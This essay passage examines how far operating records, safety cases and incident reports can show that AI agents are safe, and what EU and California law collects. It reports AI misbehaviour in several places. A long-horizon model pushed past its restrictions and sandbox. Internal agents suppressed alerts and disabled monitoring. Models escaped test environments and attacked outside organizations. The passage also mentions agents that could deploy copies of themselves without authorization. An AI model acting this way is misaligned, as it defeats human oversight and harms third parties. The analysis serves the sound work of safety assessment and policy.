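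Large providers can collect sessions much faster than one company can. RAND calculated that a fleet of 100 cars would need about 400 years to measure the death rate to within 20%. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant objected to the assumption of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day, 250 days a year, would need 14 years. But a provider's sessions come from customers with very different configurations, so even a billion sessions on practice projects would reveal little about an agent with access to a hospital's records.

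Developers also start with some knowledge of their system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits the RAND problem by combining test miles with confidence gained from design and verification. Suppose the design evidence leaves two equally likely failure rates, one in a million sessions and one in a billion. Three million clean sessions would then favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. That is a thousandth of the sessions needed without the design evidence, but the result holds only if there is good reason to exclude every rate in between.

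Littlewood and Strigini had warned about this dependence. To conclude that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure after observing only a thousand, testers must essentially believe it is that reliable before they start. Later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that other doubts then limited confidence, such as whether the testing software could recognize a failure. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

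### When the model or its permissions change

An operating record applies to the configuration that produced it. A new model may respond differently to the same request. If the model stays the same but gains permission to delete files, its earlier sessions provide no direct evidence about deletion, because it could not delete anything then. Removing permissions is usually safer and leaves more of the old record relevant.

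A developer might reply that all its previous models were safe, a kind of argument Littlewood and Strigini also considered. If each version is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of meeting the safety target, and the first $n$ all met it, the probability that the next one will is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ for someone who started with no view of that chance. After ten successes, the next version still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

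Doubt about whether the old record applies can easily outweigh the record itself. Let $A$ be the assumption that the new configuration is at least as safe as the old one. The worst case is that harm is certain if $A$ is false, so

$$P(\text{harm})\le P(\text{harm}\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)$$

If the old model's record supports a risk of 1 in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the record doesn't apply to the changed agent, the upper limit on the agent's risk is just over 1%. More sessions with the old model would hardly lower that limit. The limit is pessimistic because the agent might not cause harm even if the record doesn't apply, but lowering it requires evidence about the change.

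In the RobotCorp case, the agent loses its right to merge code after any update to the model, its surrounding software or its permissions, and can only propose changes until the new configuration passes its tests. This limits the damage while reviewers find out what the new version would have done with merge rights. The rule works only if the company knows about the update, and Lee and colleagues point out that outside providers may change a model without notice. A company that uses such a provider would need a fixed model version or regular retesting.

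### OpenAI's pause

In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that monitored internal use revealed failures the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes took actions that its instructions or its sandbox were meant to prevent. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together led to a result nobody would have approved.

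The earlier tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, so the length of the new model's sessions was a defeater for any claim that relied on them. OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
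- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The incident-derived tests have an advantage over invented scenarios because the failures happened in actual use. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour after deployment, though it gives no figures. The tests are good evidence that the company reduced the problems it knew about.

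They are weaker evidence about new problems, since OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying the same failures. Setting aside some incidents until the safeguards were finished would have made a fairer test. The model also doesn't always repeat an unwanted action in a replay, so each situation needs many runs. OpenAI doesn't report how many it used. The weeks since have been clean, but by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no other evidence should expect only an even chance of another clean period of the same length.

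A clean record also covers only monitored sessions, and even a tiny unmonitored share can include the most dangerous ones. OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic. Yet *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the company was not running its monitors of model reasoning on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

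OpenAI concludes that companies should deploy models gradually and use what they learn to improve their tests. This works well when the first failures are recoverable, as they seem to have been here. Claims about irreversible failures need stronger evidence before deployment, because gradual deployment is a poor way to discover them.

### Updating a case after deployment

Several researchers want to make this kind of learning a regular procedure. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from deployment can strengthen, weaken or invalidate a claim. It acknowledges that nobody has yet developed principled rules for making these changes.

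*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Zacchi, 2026) describes one possible method for updating confidence in a safety case's claims while the system runs. Each claim has a measurable indicator with a threshold. Confidence in the claim rises while the indicator stays within the threshold and falls immediately when it doesn't. Zacchi tried the method on a simulated system for detecting construction cones, so its value for agents is untested.

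An immediate fall in confidence makes sense when an incident shows that an assumption was false. After 30,000 clean sessions, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a single failure raises it only to about 1 in 6,300. But if the agent failed by using a production password it was never supposed to have, the safety case's claim about credentials is false, and everything that depended on that claim needs to be reviewed.

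*CUBICS* (2026), a study of machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems, observes that monitors typically report whether a system has broken a rule, not how likely it is to fail. An alert may therefore justify suspending an agent without providing a new estimate of its risk.

Companies should decide what will trigger a suspension before they see the data, or they may find a reason to excuse each incident. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. The coding agent's case could require the company to suspend the agent after any access to a production credential, and to return it to only proposing changes whenever the model version changes.

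A safety case may also need an expiry date, because attackers and models change even if the company sees no incidents. In its 2026 assessment of agents inside four AI companies, METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small unauthorized deployment of themselves but could not make it highly robust. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

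### Objections to safety cases for AI

Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on AI safety cases begins too late. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, as well as the tests it passed. AI safety cases tend to rely on testers having found nothing seriously wrong with a finished model. Updating a case with deployment data adds evidence from after release, but the case also needs evidence about how the developer trained the model and chose its safeguards.

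Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision already made. They cite a more basic criticism from Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a good case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection only if the company is willing to let the evidence change its decision.

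Developers who write their own safety cases have a reason to avoid finding dangerous abilities, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that they may unintentionally choose tests that are less likely to reveal them. Deployment data help because the developer doesn't choose every situation the agent meets, but the developer still chooses what to monitor and which alerts to count as failures. Outside reviewers can challenge these choices if they have enough access. The six DeepMind reviewers spent about four person-months on one round of review, which is slow compared with how often developers release new models.

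A coding agent creates a further difficulty because it may write some of the evidence about itself. Barrett and colleagues give the example of tests that an agent writes for its own code. The tests might share the code's mistakes, in which case passing them would show very little. They propose that nothing the agent writes should count as evidence until someone has independently established the same fact. They would also record who built each checking tool and, when counting the company's independent checks, exclude any tool the agent had worked on.

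## What each kind of evidence can justify in policy

A company writing a safety case can inspect its own agent, but a regulator usually must make decisions about agents it has never inspected. A single well-documented failure can justify some of these decisions, while others require data about the whole population a rule would affect.

### Matching the decision to the evidence

Suppose a safety measure costs $C$ and prevents a share $r$ of failures, each of which would cause harm $S$. The measure breaks even if the probability of a failure over the period is

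$$p^*=\frac{C}{rS}$$

Suppose a red team shows that a crafted email can make an office assistant leak a company's files. A patch would cost the vendor $50,000 and stop 80% of such leaks, and a leak would cost $20 million. The patch is worthwhile if the chance of a leak without it is above about 0.3%. Nobody knows the exact chance, but the vendor only has to judge whether it is above that threshold. It probably is for a product with many customers and an attack that anyone can send.

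Suppose a regulator wants every company to add a control that costs $5,000 a year per agent and prevents half of all failures, which cost an average of $20,000 each. The control breaks even if each agent has a 50% chance of failing in a given year. The red team's demonstration provides almost no evidence about whether agents fail that often.

| Decision | Evidence that can be enough |
|---|---|
| Patch a product or warn its users | One reproducible demonstration on that product |
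| Pause a deployment for a short time | One demonstration or incident, if the possible harm is severe |
| Choose which weaknesses to tackle first | How many agents have each weakness, and how often triggers reach them |
| Require a secure default setting | How many agents lack it, how many of those have something to protect, and what the change would cost users |
| Judge whether a rule worked | Failure rates before and after, measured in the same way, with a comparison group if possible |

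The downsides of a pause grow with its length, so a long pause needs more evidence than a short one. Whoever orders a pause should also say what evidence would justify ending it. Otherwise the lack of base rates that made the pause sensible could become a reason never to lift it.

To set priorities, a regulator needs to know where agents can do the most damage. Stein found that most tools that let agents act support medium-stakes work, with finance the main exception. The count of payment-capable servers therefore gives a financial regulator a reason to examine those servers first.

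Rules about default settings need more detailed data. Two in five of the internet-facing MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues measured did not require a login, so a regulator might want to mandate one for all such servers. But most of the open servers they examined held no apparent sensitive data. A narrower rule for servers that hold personal records would exempt the harmless ones, but nobody has counted how many servers it would affect.

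Judging whether a rule worked is harder still, because the rule can change the share of incidents that companies report as well as the number that occur. Suppose companies report 50 incidents in the year before a rule and 100 in the year after, while the number of agent sessions grows fivefold. Reports per session have fallen by 60%. If the rule also raised the share of incidents reported from 10% to 40%, the actual number of incidents fell from 500 to 250, and the rate per session fell by 90%. A regulator with only the two report counts could easily conclude that the rule had failed.

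### Acting before base rates exist

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that policymakers who act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave society open to serious risks.

One argument for acting early is that waiting may not produce the missing data. Companies hold most of the records needed to calculate a failure rate. If regulators promise to do nothing until the rate is known, a company with a bad record has little reason to publish it. Singer and colleagues therefore see the California law partly as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

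Evidence other than observed harm is also worth using. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded the law, draws on empirical research, historical analysis, modelling and simulations. According to Government Technology, it recommends channels for reporting the effects of AI after deployment and thresholds for when governments should intervene. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for a government to overreact to a dramatic case or dismiss an inconvenient one.

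The case against regulating from anecdotes is that a striking story often misidentifies the problem. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of AI scheming research applies to policy too. A rule inspired by the TaskRabbit story, for example, might target models that hire people on their own initiative, even though GPT-4 had a researcher's help. Demonstrations could also lead a regulator to require only prompt injection filters, which would not have helped in most of the field harms that Wang and colleagues collected.

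Kumar and colleagues' registry documents real cases, but it has no matched groups of agents with and without a given safeguard, so a regulator can't use it to decide which safeguard to make compulsory.

Under the break-even formula, if the possible harm $S$ is $10 billion, a measure that costs $1 million and prevents half of it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is at least 1 in 5,000. Because the formula justifies almost any measure if $S$ is large enough, the two sides mainly disagree about whether a demonstration shows a believable path to harm on that scale. A leaked password in a simulated office usually doesn't, but a break-in at a real company by an agent that was supposed to be isolated comes much closer to showing one.

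Early action is also easier to justify when it is temporary and requires companies to collect the data that would show whether it was necessary. A restriction that expires unless new evidence supports it does limited damage if the original fear was exaggerated, but a permanent technical standard can force companies to keep paying for a defence that attackers have learned to avoid.

### What EU law collects

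The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems classed as "high-risk" based on their use. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

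Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them (Better Regulation, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. But Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. That probably delays most of these reports too. In July, the National Law Review gave the new dates for those rules as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

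When the European Commission published a draft reporting form, it listed the aims of Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. Individual case reports can serve all of these aims, none of which requires a failure rate.

Post-market monitoring, the collection of data on a product after its release, is the Act's best chance of producing denominators. The European Commission's *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data can come from businesses that use a system, but sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities is excluded.

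Article 72 doesn't explicitly require a count of deployments or sessions, and it doesn't require providers to publish what they collect. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans. If the template required every provider to report the number of active deployments, sessions and failures, using the same definitions, regulators could calculate failure rates and compare them. If each provider chooses its own measures, regulators will find them hard to compare, just as it is hard to compare Anthropic's tool calls with OpenAI's output tokens.

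### What US law collects

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
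- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

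A developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

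The definition is so narrow that it left out the best-known agent incident of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the break-in didn't meet the threshold. It caused no known deaths or injuries, which would exclude it from at least two of the four categories.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The individual incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets. The annual report could list no incidents even after a year with several break-ins. If it does list some, readers still can't calculate a rate, because the law doesn't require developers to report how many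 sessions or deployments they had.

An October 2026 Lawfare analysis describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Government testers could record their attempts and successes, which would give a success rate with a clear denominator. But that rate would describe an unreleased model under test, not agents in use. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't check even that rate.

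| Legal source | Position in December 2026 | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| EU incident reports, general-purpose models | In force | Case reports |
| EU incident reports, high-risk systems | Probably delayed for most systems | Case reports |
| EU post-market monitoring | Guidance and template due by September 2027 | Performance data, possibly with denominators |
| California incident reports | In force | Confidential case reports |
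| California annual summary | Begins in January 2027 | Aggregated information, no denominator required |
| US pre-release access | Voluntary | Possibly test results, with no public data |

### Why reports don't add up to a rate

Aviation has long experience of this limitation. NASA collects voluntary reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. As Kumar and colleagues note, NASA merges several reports of one event into a single incident, but states that the reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen overall or establish a stable trend. The number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them as well as on how many problems occur.

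One pilot's report of a confusing runway sign can justify replacing the sign. Analysts use different data, such as accidents per flight hour, to find out whether flying is becoming safer. For AI agents, there are equivalents of the pilots' reports, but nothing yet like a public record of flight hours.

Making reports compulsory reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kumar and colleagues cite a public database of data breaches whose compilers warn that disclosure laws skew its contents. If hospitals had to report breaches and small shops didn't, hospitals would seem more prone to them. Similarly, SB 53 covers only models above its computing threshold, so its reports can't show whether smaller models cause more trouble.

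### How disclosed break-ins moved policy

Two sets of incidents have influenced policy more than any census. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. By late August it was asking California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

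On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He argues this makes it a public nuisance under state law, and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

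A lawsuit like this can rest largely on evidence from a single incident. Whether OpenAI took adequate precautions depends mainly on what it knew and did, and the detailed reports on the break-in are direct evidence of that. A failure rate would matter more to the remedy, since a judge who orders new practices will want to know roughly how much they would reduce the danger.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. One case can't show whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors. That would require comparable counts of test sessions and escapes from each company. A developer that has disclosed no break-in may have had none, missed one, or kept quiet about it.

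Bonta also uses OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This disclosure was important because METR's earlier catalogue contained no case of an agent effectively disabling a monitor. It is unreasonable to expect prosecutors to ignore published evidence, but other companies may publish less as a result. Compulsory reporting would help, especially if the penalty for hiding an incident were much larger than the penalty for having one.

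The Commission began by requesting information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests went to providers worldwide of the most advanced models. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

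Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

It isn't clear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

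The AI Office's requests for information may be more useful than a fine. If it asked every provider how many agent tests it had run with a possible route to the internet, and how many agents had got out, it could begin to estimate a base rate of escapes. It would also learn whether providers had looked for escapes in the same way. If they had not, their counts would not be comparable.

Two days after the lawsuit, California published recommendations for stronger laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

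Those incidents are a good argument for the emergency power, which the state would use on one dangerous system at a time. They are weaker evidence about what standards for every developer should require, because the amount of use and testing behind the "dozens" of cases is unknown, and the cases come from companies that looked for escapes and disclosed them. The wider reporting could be more informative if developers also had to disclose how much they use and test their agents.

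### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label that an agent attaches to its requests so that a website or other service can recognize it. Few products offer anything like this today, and the AI Agent Index found that some look like an ordinary browser to websites.

What each label refers to determines what researchers could measure with identifiers. If every copy of a product has the same label, a bank can count requests from that product, but it can't tell whether a thousand requests came from one busy agent or from a thousand customers. A separate label for each deployment would let the bank distinguish these cases. It would also let researchers calculate, for example, the share of deployments that ever make a payment, and help investigators trace a harmful action to the responsible operator.

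Labels for individual deployments are also much worse for privacy. If a person's assistant used the same label at a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, the three could combine their records on its owner. If it used a different label at each site and only the issuer could connect them, the sites could not match their records, but the issuer would hold a sensitive database and would have to do any counting across sites itself.

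Criminals would have no reason to label their agents honestly. A digital signature can stop them from copying someone else's label, but nothing forces them to use a label at all. Unlabelled traffic would therefore contain people, older agents and hostile agents in unknown proportions. Labels would help with counting cooperative agents and tracing their mistakes, but they would be a poor way to estimate how many attackers use agents.

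### Registers of deployed agents

A register would list agents whether or not they contacted a particular service. The AI Act already provides for an EU database of high-risk AI systems, but registering a system is different from registering each place where it runs. For example, 10,000 businesses might use the same office assistant and each give it different permissions. To measure exposure, a register would have to record how the agent is configured in each deployment, such as whether it can make payments, run commands or read confidential data.

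A register would miss many agents, because hobbyists and small companies might not know about the duty to register and some operators would ignore it. Its coverage would also depend on location. Stein estimates that about half of action-tool downloads come from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and a twentieth from China, though the data probably under-represent places that use other download services. A register limited to Western Europe would cover only about a fifth of this activity.

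Auditors could use capture-recapture to estimate what share of agents is missing from a register. If they found 200 agents in randomly chosen organizations and 60 of those were on the register, they could estimate its coverage at about 30%, provided that unregistered agents were as easy to find as registered ones.

Keeping the register current would be expensive. Stein detected AI assistance in 55% of new MCP servers in January 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, so developers can probably create tools faster than officials can process forms. Owners would also forget to remove agents they no longer used. A public list of companies whose agents can make payments would greatly help thieves, so the detailed entries would have to stay confidential.

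A compulsory survey would be cheaper than a census and would serve many of the same purposes. A random sample of 1,000 organizations could estimate the share that let agents make payments without approval to within about 3 percentage points, if they all answered accurately. A survey couldn't trace an agent after an incident or count very rare configurations, but it would give a regulator most of the information needed to write a rule about defaults.

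### Shared usage statistics

Model providers could supply denominators without naming any customer. These might include counts of active deployments, sessions and tool calls, broken down by the agents' permissions. Providers would have to use the same definitions, since a "session" can be a two-minute edit or a job that runs all weekend.

Companies may object that the figures would reveal their sales or plans to competitors. This is a fair objection to publishing exact numbers for every type of customer, but a denominator doesn't have to be exact. If a provider rounded 12.3 million sessions to 12 million, the calculated rate of serious failures would be only 2.5% too high. An independent body could also combine several providers' figures before publishing them.

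Rare failures are harder to publish safely, because a description of one unusual incident can identify the customer even without a name. Regulators could keep those descriptions confidential while publishing rounded denominators and totals. Outside researchers could then calculate an overall rate but couldn't check how a company had classified its failures.

Provider statistics would also miss agents that run on downloaded models, and they might count an agent twice if it uses two providers' models. Providers often don't know what a customer's software does with a model's output, so they would need operators' help to classify agents' permissions. A regulator could combine the providers' totals with a survey of operators, which would cover permissions and provide an estimate of how many agents run on downloaded models.
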